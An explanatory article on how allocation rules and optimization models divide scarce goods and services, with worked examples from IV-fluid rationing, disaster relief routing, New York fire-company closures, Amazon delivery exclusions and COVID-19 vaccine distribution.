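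The fair-share setting works differently in the version of the software that plans individual orders. SAP states that the optimizer there can't divide supply proportionally within a fair-share group. It fills each demand completely, in order of requested date, until supply runs out, so a customer with a late date may get nothing.

Distance can also affect who runs short. The program slightly lowers the penalty for non-delivery for each day that a demand lies in the future, and a customer a week's drive away has to be planned for a week ahead. Unless the planner corrects for this, the plan favors nearer customers, even if the planner didn't intend it. In one SAP exercise, trainees cancel the effect by raising the non-delivery cost from 11,000 to 11,140 for a customer seven days away and to 11,100 for one five days away. Three customers who each want 100 units then get 50 each from a stock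 of 150.

Sharing can also reduce the total delivered. In another support note, SAP describes a case in which a simpler planning method split each period's capacity between a customer who could wait five periods and one who couldn't wait at all. Serving the second customer first would have met more demand.

### Three ways to divide a shortage

Suppliers can divide stock by a fixed rule instead of using penalties. *Priority Rules and Other Inequitable Rationing Methods* starts from three requirements for how a division should respond when the set of customers or the supply changes. If goods come in whole units, only priority rules, which serve customers in a strict order, satisfy all three. If goods are finely divisible and the unit of measurement makes no difference, exactly three methods satisfy the requirements and also give equal shares to equal demands. Supply chain researchers usually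 call them proportional, linear and uniform division.

Suppose three hospitals need 30, 60 and 110 cases of a drug, and the supplier has 140. The shortage is 60 cases.

| | Hospital A (needs 30) | Hospital B (needs 60) | Hospital C (needs 110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: same fill rate | 21 (70%) | 42 (70%) | 77 (70%) |
| Linear: same number missing | 10 (33%) | 40 (67%) | 90 (82%) |
| Uniform: same quantity, up to the need | 30 (100%) | 55 (92%) | 55 (50%) |

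Linear division is hardest on the smallest hospital, and uniform division on the largest. Each rule is also a form of maximin, but under a different measure of how well off a hospital is. Proportional division maximizes the lowest fill rate, uniform division maximizes the smallest delivery, and linear division minimizes the largest number of cases that any hospital is short.

*Fairness ideals in inventory allocation* (Spiliotopoulou and Conte, 2021) describes proportional division, which gives every customer the same fraction of its order, as widely used and perhaps the most intuitive of the three rules. Many Japanese companies used it after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, while Intel uses a uniform policy when chips are short.

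### Why do customers inflate their orders?

The table above assumes that the supplier knows what each hospital needs. Usually the supplier only sees what each one orders. If Hospital B orders 90 cases when it needs 60, and the others order honestly, its delivery changes as follows:

| | B orders 60 | B orders 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 42 | 54.8 |
| Linear | 40 | 60 |
| Uniform | 55 | 55 |

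Under linear division, B gets everything it needs by exaggerating its order, and Hospital A's delivery falls from 10 cases to none. Under proportional division, B gains less, but its extra cases still come from the honest hospitals. Under uniform division, B gains nothing by ordering more, because the size of its order no longer affects its share.

Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere analysed this problem in 1999. According to Spiliotopoulou and Conte's summary of the research, many allocation rules give retailers a reason to order more than they need, but rules such as uniform division limit the problem because a larger order doesn't bring a larger delivery. If every customer doubles its order under a proportional rule, the deliveries stay the same, but the supplier no longer knows how much anyone needs.

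People seem to inflate their orders less than fully strategic players would. Spiliotopoulou and Conte cite laboratory experiments that found this, and another in which rewarding accurate past forecasts significantly reduced the exaggeration. Basing shares on past purchases can also discourage inflated orders, but it penalizes customers whose needs have recently grown.

### The IV-fluid shortage of 2024

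In late September 2024, flooding from Hurricane Helene closed a North Carolina factory owned by the medical supplier Baxter. The plant made about 60% of the intravenous (IV) fluids used in the United States, or 1.5 million bags a day, according to the American Hospital Association's *Baxter to Increase Allocations for IV Solution Supplies to Hospitals* (2024). *IV fluid shortages worsened by Hurricane Helene likely to linger*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes hospitals delaying non-urgent surgery and giving patients drinks such as Gatorade instead of a drip.

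Baxter rationed by type of customer. For its most sought-after fluids, it first set allocations of 40% for direct customers and 10% for distributors. On 9 October it raised both to 60%. It also raised the allocation of IV solutions and nutrition products for designated children's hospitals to 100%, because their patients were especially vulnerable.

Under the first rule, if two buyers each normally got 1,000 bags, the direct customer would get 400 and the distributor 100, even though a hospital supplied by that distributor could have had the same patients and the same need as one that bought directly. The gap for patients may have been smaller, since distributors and hospitals could have had stock of their own. Even after 9 October, equal percentages for distributors didn't guarantee equal percentages for the hospitals they supplied, because each distributor still had to divide its share.

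The evidence is too thin to tell whether small or rural hospitals fared worse, as they might have, particularly if they relied more on distributors. Neither AHA nor CIDRAP breaks down the allocations by hospital size or location, and neither reports how distributors divided what they received. AHA's bulletin also doesn't state whether the percentages applied to current orders or past purchases, so it's unclear whether a hospital could have gained by ordering more. Neither account attributes the percentages to an optimizer. Baxter's managers could have set them by hand, with the same consequences for hospitals.

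### What do retailers call fair?

Most of these rules come from suppliers. Spiliotopoulou and Conte asked what the people receiving the stock would choose. In their main experiments, 84 students played retailers who each shared a warehouse with one other. Each could see how much both needed and proposed a split. The computer picked one of the two proposals at random, and the students' rewards depended on their profits. In some versions both retailers had the same profit margin, and in others one earned three times as much per unit as the other.

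Many of the proposals were selfish. When stock was short, participants asked for less than their full demand in only 29–50% of rounds, depending on the version. When the researchers picked one player in advance to make the decision, the share fell to 10–17%.

The researchers used the pattern of proposals to estimate which idea of fairness each participant was balancing against profit. In shortages, they estimated that 62% to 71% favoured equal fill rates and about a quarter favoured equal quantities. With a surplus, where the retailers had to absorb unwanted stock, most participants favoured splitting the excess equally. Profit margins are decisive under the newsvendor rule, but they had no significant effect here, even when a calculator on the screen showed both retailers' profits.

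In a follow-up, retailers rated splits instead of proposing them. When a preset rule divided scarce stock, they rated as fair 66% of proportional splits, 65% of linear ones, 45% of uniform ones, and 25% of those that maximized the lower of the two profits. Other students, playing warehouse managers on a fixed wage, chose the proportional split in 11% of shortages and the uniform one in 44%, but their retailers rated the proportional split fair most often.

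This is decent evidence that customers dislike rules that ignore how much they need, but weaker evidence that they prefer proportional to linear division, because the ratings were so close. The participants were also students with modest sums at stake, and a hospital that has run out of saline might judge equal fill rates differently. Everyone's true demand was visible too, so nobody could gain from exaggerating it.

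### Equal fill rates when requests arrive one by one

Dividing supplies proportionally is easy once all the requests are known. In spring 2020, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency had to send medical equipment to some states before it knew what others would need. Filling each request in full as it arrived would have favoured states where the pandemic struck first. In *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021) looked for a policy that keeps the lowest fill rate, the share of a state's need that is met, as high as possible when each state asks once and the planner can't revise a decision.

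Their policy divides the remaining supply between the current request and the expected total of all later ones:

allocation = supply left × current request / (current request + expected later requests).

When requests arrive one at a time, the planner can multiply the remaining supply by the current request's share of current and expected later requests, and give the customer that amount or the full request, whichever is smaller. Suppose there are 100 ventilators. The first state asks for 40, and the planner expects later requests to total 120. The state gets 100 × 40/160 = 25, a fill rate of 62.5%. The second asks for 80, with 40 more expected, and gets 75 × 80/120 = 50, again 62.5%. If the third asks for 40 as expected, it gets the last 25 and all three have the same fill rate. If it asks for 60, its fill rate drops to 42%, whereas a planner who had known this in advance could have filled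 56% of each state's request.

Manshadi and colleagues proved that the lowest fill rate under this policy averages at least half of what would be possible if total demand were certain to equal its expected value. For any given number of states and level of scarcity, no policy can guarantee more. They also simulated 1,000 epidemics spreading through four locations, with supply equal to average demand. The lowest fill rate averaged 0.78 under their policy and 0.83 with perfect foresight. The best fixed percentage was 100%, which amounts to first come, first served, and it averaged only 0.54. A fixed percentage can do better when total demand is fairly predictable, but total demand varied a great deal in these simulations.

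Manshadi and colleagues also distinguish fairness in outcomes from fairness in expectations. If a coin toss gives one of two states everything, each state has an expected fill rate of 50%, but the lowest fill rate is always zero because the other state gets nothing. They mostly aim for fair outcomes, on the grounds that each state lives through a rare disaster only once.

The paper's policy divides supplies in proportion to requests, so anyone who exaggerated a request would get a larger share. The paper assumes that requests are honest, on the grounds that officials can verify needs in a disaster and that US law punishes false claims. That assumption seems more plausible for a count of hospitalized patients than for a forecast of next month's count.

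Even when requests are honest, strict equality can limit how much customers receive. *Scheduling and Allocation of Uncertain, Scarce, Equitable, and Perishable Supply* (Orgut and Reusken, 2026) studies food pantries that must give each household a fixed collection day before they know what donations will arrive. If Monday's food covers 30% of what Monday's households need, an equal fill rate rule limits households later in the week to 30% of their need, however much arrives on Wednesday.

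In one example, four recipients need 280 pounds of food in total, and deliveries of 40, 90 and 50 pounds arrive over three days. If everyone collects on the first day, each gets 14% of what they need and 140 pounds go undistributed. If everyone collects on the last day, each gets 64%, but the food has waited almost a day on average. If two collect on the first day and two on the last, all the food is used, but the first pair get 31% of what they need and the second pair get 93%.

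Orgut and Reusken then simulated a five-day week using US figures on household size and food insecurity. Allowing modest differences in fill rates let the pantry hand out more food, and earlier. The improvement levelled off by the time the permitted gap reached 25 percentage points. Their objective function rewards early distribution, so part of the improvement reflects the value they placed on speed. A pantry that mostly gives out tinned food would have less reason to accept the gap than one that gives out fresh vegetables.

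## How do routing and location models decide who waits?

Sometimes vehicles are in short supply. A relief agency may have enough water for everyone, but each truck can only be in one place at a time, so somebody gets their water last. Planners use routing models to choose the order in which vehicles visit places, and location models to choose where to station vehicles before anyone calls for one. They mostly feed these models distances and travel times. If they don't rank the communities themselves, the ranking depends on what the model minimizes.

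### One truck, two communities

Suppose a truck is delivering water after a flood. A hamlet of 10 people lies 2 hours west of the depot, and a town of 100 people lies 3 hours east. The only road between them passes the depot, and the truck carries enough for both.

| | Hamlet first | Town first |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time, including the return | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Hamlet's wait | 2 hours | 8 hours |
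| Town's wait | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| Average wait per stop | 4.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Total waiting | 720 person-hours | 380 person-hours |
| Longest wait | 7 hours | 8 hours |

A commercial routing program usually minimizes driving time or cost. Here the two orders tie, so the program returns whichever it finds first, which could depend on how someone sorted the list of addresses. That choice changes the town's wait by four hours and the hamlet's by six.

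If the program minimizes total waiting, the truck goes to the town first. If it minimizes the longest wait, which is maximin applied to time, the truck goes to the hamlet first. The 100 people in the town then have the longest wait, although the plan may look like protection for a small place. They wait four extra hours so that nobody has to wait an eighth hour.

Even "minimize the average wait" is ambiguous, because a modeler can average over people, which favours the town, or over stops, which favours the hamlet. A modeler who averages over stops gives each hamlet resident ten times the weight of each town resident, perhaps without noticing.

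### Cheap routes and fast ones

In *Routing for Relief Efforts*, Campbell, Vandenbussche and Hermann (2008) doubted that cost-minimizing routes suit disaster relief. They tried minimizing the latest arrival time or the average arrival time instead, for a single vehicle and for fleets. In some types of problem, the resulting routes differed significantly from the cost-minimizing ones. They also proved limits on how badly cost-minimizing routes can perform on the new objectives, and examined how much the new routes could add to costs.

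One such limit holds for a single truck if every road takes equally long in both directions. Suppose the quickest way to reach everyone takes *P* hours. The truck can return from the last stop in at most *P* hours by retracing its route, so the shortest round trip takes at most 2*P* hours. The last community on the shortest round trip therefore waits at most twice as long as the last community on the quickest route.

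Most people may still fare much worse than that. If the hamlet were 20 hours west of the depot and the town 1 hour east, the driving would take 42 hours in either order, but the average person would wait about 3 hours if the town came first and 39 if the hamlet did. A planner who looked only at cost would have no reason to prefer either order.

In *Models for relief routing*, Huang, Smilowitz and Balcik (2012) separated three goals: efficiency (low cost), efficacy (quick and sufficient deliveries) and equity (comparable service for everyone). They examined how each goal affects the shape of the routes and the division of supplies, and drew routing principles from the results. If fairness affects the routes, a planner who chooses the cheapest routes first and then tries to divide the cargo fairly may get a worse result.

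Planners also need a way to measure equity. *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution* (Mostajabdaveh, Salman and Gutjahr, 2025) reports that Huang and colleagues used differences between recipients' service levels, which depend on the speed and size of each delivery. Such gaps can be misleading on their own. In the truck example, the gap between the two waits is five hours whichever community comes first. With a second truck, the hamlet would wait two hours and the town three, and a planner could close the gap by delaying the hamlet's water for an hour, which would help nobody.

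### What does an hour of waiting cost?

Adding up person-hours treats the eighth hour without water as no worse than the first. In *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013) proposed using deprivation cost instead. Deprivation cost is the monetary value of people's suffering from lacking a good or service, and it rises the longer people go without it. The researchers recommended that relief planners minimize social cost, the sum of deprivation cost and logistics cost.

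*Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics* (Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras, 2016) criticizes the usual alternatives. If the fixed penalty for a missed delivery is too low, the program skips distant places, as SAP's program can. Modelers can instead require a minimum level of service everywhere, but in a severe shortage there may be no plan that meets the requirement. They then loosen it until the program finds a plan, which makes the result arbitrary. Minimizing unmet demand ignores how long each place has already gone without supplies. It also assumes that needs accumulate, although a person who has had no food for three days can't eat three days' worth when it arrives.

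Their own formula counts the growing suffering of people a delivery passes over, including suffering between a place's last delivery and the end of the planning period. Leaving out the suffering after the last delivery would be like setting the time horizon too short.

To see how rising deprivation cost affects the route, suppose that a person's cost after *t* hours is exp(*kt*), where *k* sets how fast suffering grows. The totals are:

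- hamlet first: 10 exp(2*k*) + 100 exp(7*k*)
- town first: 100 exp(3*k*) + 10 exp(8*k*)

When *k* is large, almost all the cost falls on whoever comes last, so the choice depends on how 100 exp(7*k*) compares with 10 exp(8*k*). The two are equal when exp(*k*) = 10, which means *k* is about 2.3 per hour.

| Growth in suffering per hour | *k* | Cost, hamlet first | Cost, town first |
|---|---|---|---|
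| Doubles | 0.69 | 12,840 | 3,360 |
| Grows fivefold | 1.61 | 7.8 million | 3.9 million |
| Grows twelvefold | 2.48 | 3.58 billion | 4.30 billion |

The hamlet goes first only if suffering grows about tenfold every hour, which seems implausible for a few hours without water. Slower growth can be enough when distances are longer. If the town were nine hours away instead of three, the hamlet would go first once suffering doubled every two and a half hours.

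As *k* rises, the plan approaches the one that minimizes the longest wait, much as alpha-fairness approaches maximin as alpha rises. But *k* is supposed to describe how people suffer, so researchers can try to measure it.

Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations*, estimated deprivation cost with a stated-choice survey in parts of Colombia that had experienced floods and earthquakes. In such a survey, people choose between hypothetical options, and researchers infer the cost of a wait from those choices. For example, someone who is indifferent between paying $20 for supplies today and getting them free tomorrow puts the cost of a day's wait at $20. Cantillo and colleagues asked about a basket of basic supplies and found that deprivation cost rises with time at an increasing rate.

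This supports the general shape of the curve. The exact numbers are less reliable, because people imagining a third day without supplies may misjudge what it would be like.

A more basic objection is that willingness to pay reflects income, as it does with the value of a statistical life. If each hour of waiting has a constant value, the truck should visit the hamlet first when an hour is worth more than 6.7 times as much to a hamlet resident as to a town resident. Hamlet residents could pass that threshold because they are richer, even if they suffer no more than town residents. Cantillo and colleagues include respondents' socioeconomic characteristics in their models, which can help researchers detect such differences, but planners still have to decide whether the differences should affect who gets water.

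Planners can respond as government agencies do, by giving everyone the same average curve. Within a single operation, this stops the model from favoring rich communities over poor ones because they would pay more for relief. But the model still weighs the dollar value of suffering against spending on fuel and wages. If it costs $500 to reach ten people and a survey values their relief at $40 each, the model would leave them without supplies. It would send the truck if a survey in a richer country had valued their relief at $80 each. An agency that has already set aside money for transport could avoid this by minimizing deprivation cost within that budget.

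Even if planners could measure suffering perfectly, they would still have to decide how to distribute it. Holguín-Veras and colleagues want the greatest good for the greatest number, so they add up everyone's deprivation cost. Mostajabdaveh and colleagues cite Gutjahr's earlier finding that minimizing this total didn't ensure equity. In a case study of the 2015 Nepal earthquake, adding a measure of inequality made the plan much more equal with little loss of effectiveness.

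### How can inequity fall by a third at no cost?

Mostajabdaveh and colleagues study the first hours after an earthquake, when a depot holds less than the shelters need. Their program chooses both the trucks' routes and the amount each shelter receives. It minimizes

average unmet share + λ × average gap,

where a person's unmet share is the fraction of their need that goes unfilled. The average gap compares the unmet shares of every possible pair of people. (Comparing people instead of shelters stops a camp of 10 from counting as much as a camp of 1,000.) The researchers set λ to ½ and also capped total driving time. By lowering the cap step by step, they traced the trade-off frontier between driving time and their combined measure of unmet need and inequity.

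They tested the method on data from the 2011 earthquake in Van, Turkey, and on predicted data for Kartal, a district of Istanbul. When limits on driving time were loose, the method reduced the Gini index by 34% on average compared with a program that only minimized total unmet demand, without leaving any more demand unmet.

The improvement doesn't increase total unmet demand because many plans have the same total. If a depot has 100 kits for two camps of 100 people each, total unmet demand is 100 whether each camp gets 50 kits or one camp gets them all. A program that minimizes only the total may return either plan. In all the test cases with loose time limits, the fairer formula found the most equal plan among those with the lowest total. So the 34% measures inequality that the simpler formula allowed without lowering the total.

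Perfect equality increased unmet demand by 50% on average. Truck capacity can cause this. Suppose a depot has 100 kits and two trucks that carry 50 each. One truck serves shelters with 100 people, and the other serves shelters with 50.

| | Both trucks full | Equal fill rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fill rate on the first route | 50% | 50% |
| Fill rate on the second route | 100% | 50% |
| People without a kit | 50 | 75 |
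| Score with λ = ½ (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The fill rates on these routes can be equal only if the second truck leaves half empty, which helps nobody on the first route. The program would choose that plan only if λ were above 0.75. Mostajabdaveh and colleagues keep λ at or below ½ because a higher value can reward a plan for making some people worse off and nobody better off.

The program can also change the routes so that each truck serves 75 people. The researchers proved that the best plan can always give everyone on the same route the same fill rate. So when trucks are too small to equalize the routes, a shelter's supply depends on which other shelters share its truck.

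Tighter limits on driving time brought back the conflict between fairness and reducing total unmet demand. In one Kartal case, the researchers tried ten limits. Fairness added between 4% and 15% to unmet demand under the three middle limits, but nothing under the four loosest or the three tightest. All of these tests assumed that planners knew the shelters' needs and the state of the roads, which they may not know well after a real earthquake.

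### New York's fire companies

A fire department has to station its engines before it knows where the next fire will be. In 1968, New York's fire department began working on this problem with the New York City-RAND Institute, which did research for the city. Annual alarms more than tripled between 1956 and 1969, to about 240,000.

RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) describes one of the project's main tools. It predicts the average travel time in a region from the region's area, the number of fire companies there, the alarm rate and the time that each alarm keeps companies busy. Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, two of the project's researchers, had published the square-root law behind this kind of model in 1973. In simplified form,

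distance ≈ *c* × √(area / (companies − companies busy)),

where *c* is a constant that depends on the street layout.

Suppose two districts each cover 9 square miles, *c* is 1, and no companies are busy:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 4 |
| Average distance | 1.00 miles | 1.50 miles |
| Average distance after one closure | 1.06 miles | 1.73 miles |
| Fires per year | 900 | 100 |
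| Extra miles to all fires in a year | 55 | 23 |

A planner who compares average distances would close a company in A, where the engines would still arrive sooner than in B, but a planner who adds up the extra distance to every fire would close a company in B. District A may have nine companies because it has so many fires.

The RAND team's method was less crude than this. In a 1975 article, quoted by Thomson (2012) in the magazine Fire Engineering, the team said it looked for areas with favourable response times where the city could close a company and still match response times in other regions "of the same hazard." This comparison protects a district like A only if the hazard categories reflect how often it burns. The team also presumed that faster responses would save lives and property, but acknowledged that "the magnitude of the effects is unknown."

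In November 1972, New York City disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others. In areas with many fires, it also began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that seemed less serious. In *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975), Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues credited the project with saving more than $5 million a year, reducing companies' workloads and distributing companies more equitably.

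Thomson says the city cut 35 companies between 1972 and 1975, a total that presumably includes the first six. In 1975 the city also reduced engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five.

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, two urban epidemiologists, attacked the project for years. By Thomson's account, they argued that RAND should have used records of deaths, injuries, damage and the availability of fire companies instead of calculated travel times, and that the team had validated its models only against a simulation. They also found that the city had generally removed companies from areas with many fires, and concluded that the cuts had set off a spreading epidemic of fires.

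The square-root formula helps explain their concern about availability. When all nine of District A's companies are available, closing one adds 0.06 miles to the average distance to the next fire. On a very busy night, when seven companies are already out, having one fewer adds 0.9 miles, raising the average from 2.1 miles to 3. A calculation based on average conditions can therefore miss much of the harm.

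The RAND researchers replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues, 1980). They complained that the Wallaces had been repeating their allegations for more than three years, and that the paper the Wallaces were supposedly commenting on barely mentioned New York. This is a fair complaint about where the Wallaces chose to raise their criticism, but it doesn't bear on whether the criticism was right.

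RAND's own *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), which examined 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970, bears more directly on the dispute. In nine out of ten cases, the estimated share of fires that were serious on arrival increased with the distance the first company had travelled. In wood-frame and other non-fireproof buildings, that share typically rose by about 5% per mile.

That finding supports the team's assumption that distance matters, though RAND published it after the cuts. If the rise is proportional, an extra mile would increase the share of serious fires from, say, 5% to 5.25%. It would then be hard to blame a wave of destruction on slightly longer trips by the first company. But the study covers only the first company to arrive, in years before the cuts, so it can't show what happened when the second and third companies were busy elsewhere or when crews were smaller.

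### What did the model decide, and what did the city?

RAND attributed the recent changes in the number and location of fire companies only "partially" to its travel-time analysis. The analysis could help officials choose which companies to close or move, but it couldn't determine whether New York should have 369 companies or 375. The total depended on how much fire protection the city chose to buy, the kind of decision that Calabresi and Bobbitt call first-order. The travel-time model also doesn't include crew size, so the 1975 crew reductions did not result from it. It is harder to tell how many of the later closures followed RAND's advice and how many the city would have made anyway.

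Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an excerpt from their 1998 book, tell a political history centred on the project. They describe how Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, used RAND's fire data in a 1970 memo that proposed a period of "benign neglect" on the issue of race. Moynihan linked many of the fires to arson and social pathology, which the Wallaces regard as a misuse of the data. They also describe "planned shrinkage", a policy of withdrawing services from declining neighbourhoods, which Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, publicly urged in 1976.

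Starr's proposal came after the 1972–75 closures, though the Wallaces argue that the city was already following such a policy. Their account is good evidence that some powerful people saw fires in poor neighbourhoods as a reason to withdraw, but weaker evidence that the formula caused the fires. They report that fires were already spreading in 1968, when the city opened 16 new companies in poor neighbourhoods, and that landlords were also abandoning buildings. The cuts can't have started the rise in fires, but they could have made it much worse.

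The journalist Joe Flood brought the story to a wider audience in *The Fires* (2010), whose subtitle blames a computer formula, among other things, for burning down New York. Kolesar (2012) viewed the project much more favourably. *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation* examines the technical and nontechnical reasons for the project's high impact and offers them as lessons for other large modeling efforts. This doesn't answer the Wallaces' main objection, because a city can implement a model successfully and still be using the wrong measure.

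Later closures suggest that the choice of measure matters even without RAND. New York used response times and two measures of workload to choose six fire companies to close in 2003 and 20 more to list for closure in 2011. Thomson mapped these 26 companies against more than 21,000 serious fires from 2002 to 2010. Twenty-one of them were in or next to areas with the most fires and medical calls. In census tracts with above-average numbers of serious fires, 22% of residents lived in poverty, compared with 14% elsewhere.

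Thomson argues that the city adds companies where there are many fires, which shortens response times there. When money runs out, the short response times make those companies look expendable. This is plausible, but the maps alone can't establish it. If most fire companies are in or near high-fire areas, most of the companies on a random list of 26 would be in or near those areas too. A better test would compare the companies on the list with all the others.

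The maps show how little a citywide average reveals. The department reported an average response time of 4 minutes 3 seconds for structural fires. In Thomson's data, about 46% of serious fires had response times over 4 minutes. The national guideline calls for an engine to arrive within 4 minutes' travel time in 90% of incidents.

### Two ZIP codes in Washington

The fire department included every neighbourhood in its calculations, but a company can exclude an address before any optimizer plans a route. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., accused Amazon of doing this to two predominantly Black ZIP codes east of the Anacostia River, 20019 and 20020.

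According to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* (2024), Amazon stopped using its own trucks for Prime deliveries in two ZIP codes in Wards 7 and 8 in June 2022. It relied instead on outside carriers such as UPS and the US Postal Service, which were often slower. About 48,000 residents still paid full price for Prime, the company's subscription for fast delivery. The share of Prime packages arriving within two days in those ZIP codes fell from more than 72% in 2021 to about 25% by 2023, while the citywide share rose to more than 74%.

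Amazon said it had acted only to protect drivers. In *Lawsuit*, an Associated Press report, Hadero (2024) quotes a spokesperson who described "specific and targeted acts" against people delivering its packages there. The spokesperson called the change a "deliberate choice" and said that claims it was discriminatory or deceptive were "categorically false."

Neither side attributed the decision to an optimizer. But an exclusion has a different effect from a penalty. If Amazon had penalized risky stops, its planning software could still have sent a truck when the benefit was large enough, or at a safer time of day. Once Amazon had ruled out its own trucks, they could not return until someone changed the rule, however many customers were waiting.

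The attorney general accepted that companies may change their operations to protect employees. The lawsuit was about hiding the change from customers who were paying for fast delivery. *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026), a Washington blog post, reprints the attorney general's announcement of a settlement on 1 October 2026. Amazon, which had ended the exclusion in April, agreed to refund $7.25 million in membership fees and pay a $1 million penalty. It apparently remains free to exclude areas again, but the settlement includes safeguards to help customers make informed decisions about Prime if it does.

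## How were scarce COVID-19 vaccines divided?

The first COVID-19 vaccines authorized in the United States arrived in December 2020, and for months there were too few. Doses were divided in stages, with an international program sharing them among countries, national governments among regions, and hospitals among their staff. Most of the formulas were much simpler than a routing model, and some just divided one number by another. Someone still had to decide whether to count residents, health workers, deaths or years of life, and each choice puts different people at the front of the queue.

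### Equal shares for every country

More than 170 countries joined COVAX, a program for buying vaccines together. The World Health Organization (WHO) led it with two vaccine organizations, Gavi and CEPI. *Covax must go beyond proportional allocation of covid vaccines* (Herzog, Norheim and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan that WHO set out in September 2020. Each country would first receive enough vaccine for 3% of its population, with priority for health workers, and then more until it reached 20%, with priority for people at high risk. WHO would consider how badly the epidemic threatened each country only after every country had reached 20%.

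This method divides vaccines in proportion to population, so fill rates are equal only if every country's need is also proportional to its population. Herzog and colleagues argue that needs were far from proportional. When they wrote, New Zealand had recorded 25 deaths from COVID-19 and Taiwan seven, yet both would receive the same share per person as countries with thousands of deaths. WHO's own ethical framework called for equal respect, which Herzog and colleagues take to mean giving equal consideration to people's different needs. That can require treating people differently.

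Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, has three phases:

- First, send doses where each one prevents the most loss of life, measured in standard expected years of life lost.
- Then also count how much each dose would raise national income and reduce poverty.
- Finally, give priority to the countries where the virus is spreading fastest.

The standard measure applies the world's highest life expectancy to every country, so a death at 50 counts the same in a poor country as in a rich one. A formula that used each country's own life expectancy would give more weight to preventing the death in the rich country, where a 50-year-old might expect to live 35 more years, compared with 20 in the poor one.

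The model still counts a death at 30 as worse than a death at 80, which some ethicists reject. *Combatting Covid-19* quotes this premise and calls the model "unethically selective".

Another option was to allocate vaccine to countries by their number of health workers and older people, since most countries meant to vaccinate these groups first. In Lab News' *Ensuring ‘fair and equitable’ distribution of COVID-19 vaccines*, Emanuel objects that richer countries have more of both per person, so this rule would send them more vaccine.

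The practical argument for equal shares was that rich countries might not join a program that promised them nothing. WHO's chief scientist warned that with a very idealistic model "you may be left with nothing." Herzog and colleagues reply that 20% was too little to attract rich countries, many of which had already bought more than that directly from manufacturers. They add that rich countries should prefer a rule that would help them in a serious outbreak. That seems right for a country that can't predict its epidemic, but less so for New Zealand, which could expect to get very little under that rule.

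It's also unclear how many more lives a needs-based rule would have saved. Herzog and colleagues cite a model in which sharing the first two billion doses by population prevented nearly twice as many deaths as letting the 50 richest countries take them. But that model compares population shares with hoarding, so it doesn't test their own proposal. *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine*, another modelling study, found that population shares were efficient and equitable for a supply of that size.

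The formula applied only to the doses that COVAX could get, so changing it could not have redirected doses that rich countries had already bought. *A review on COVID-19 transmission, epidemiological features, prevention and vaccination* reports that by August 2021 the United Kingdom, France and the United States had each vaccinated more than 40% of their people, while Zambia, Sudan and Nigeria had each vaccinated less than 10%. The review attributes this gap to direct purchases by rich countries and a shortage of funds.

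### Equal shares for every adult

In the United States, a federal program called Operation Warp Speed divided the doses with software called Tiberius. The Department of War's *Pro Rata Vaccine Distribution is Fair, Equitable* explains the calculation, which Alex Azar, the health secretary, approved on 6 November 2020. Each week, officials entered an estimate of the coming supply and held back about 5% as a safety stock. The software then divided the rest by adult population:

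doses for a state = (expected supply − safety stock) × state's adults / all adults.

If officials expected a million doses, a state with 2% of the country's adults would get 2% of 950,000, or 19,000. Tiberius calculated this for 64 jurisdictions: the 50 states, eight territories and associated states, and six large cities. Five federal agencies had their own shares.

Even this simple count required judgement. Officials approximated because some people served by the Defense Department were also counted in the figures for states or the Veterans Health Administration. They also added a supplement for states where tribal health centres had chosen to get vaccine from the state instead of the Indian Health Service.

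Azar's approval reversed an earlier plan. On 23 October, a senior health official had told reporters that doses would be allocated according to the number of people in high-risk groups, according to Michigan Public's *Initial Batch Of COVID-19 Vaccines Will Go To States Based On Population* (2020). An advisory committee to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was still deciding which groups those were. By the time it recommended starting with health care personnel and residents of long-term care facilities on 1 December (Dooling, Marin and colleagues, *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Updated Interim Recommendation*, 2020), the government had committed to allocating doses by adult population.

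Suppose two states have the same number of adults, but State A has 100,000 health workers and State B has 200,000. Each state gets enough vaccine for 25,000 people a week and gives it to health workers first. This is the share of health workers each could vaccinate, compared with a plan that divided the same doses by number of health workers:

| End of week | State A, equal shares | State B, equal shares | Both states, shares by health workers |
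|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

State A finishes in four weeks and moves on to lower-priority groups. By the end of week 8, it has vaccinated 100,000 people in those groups, while some of State B's health workers have waited the full eight weeks. The country as a whole has departed from the national priority order, even though both states followed it exactly.

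Washington, D.C., was an extreme case. Its first shipment was 6,825 doses, enough for about 8% of its roughly 85,000 front-line health workers, according to WTOP's *DC reveals COVID-19 vaccine rollout plan* (2020). Maryland Matters' *Maryland Health Care Workers with D.C. Jobs Could Lose Out* explains that roughly three quarters of the city's health workers lived in Maryland or Virginia, so the formula counted them there. Each state then sent the city 8,000 doses from its own supply, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported. These doses more than tripled the city's supply, but they depended on the neighbours' goodwill.

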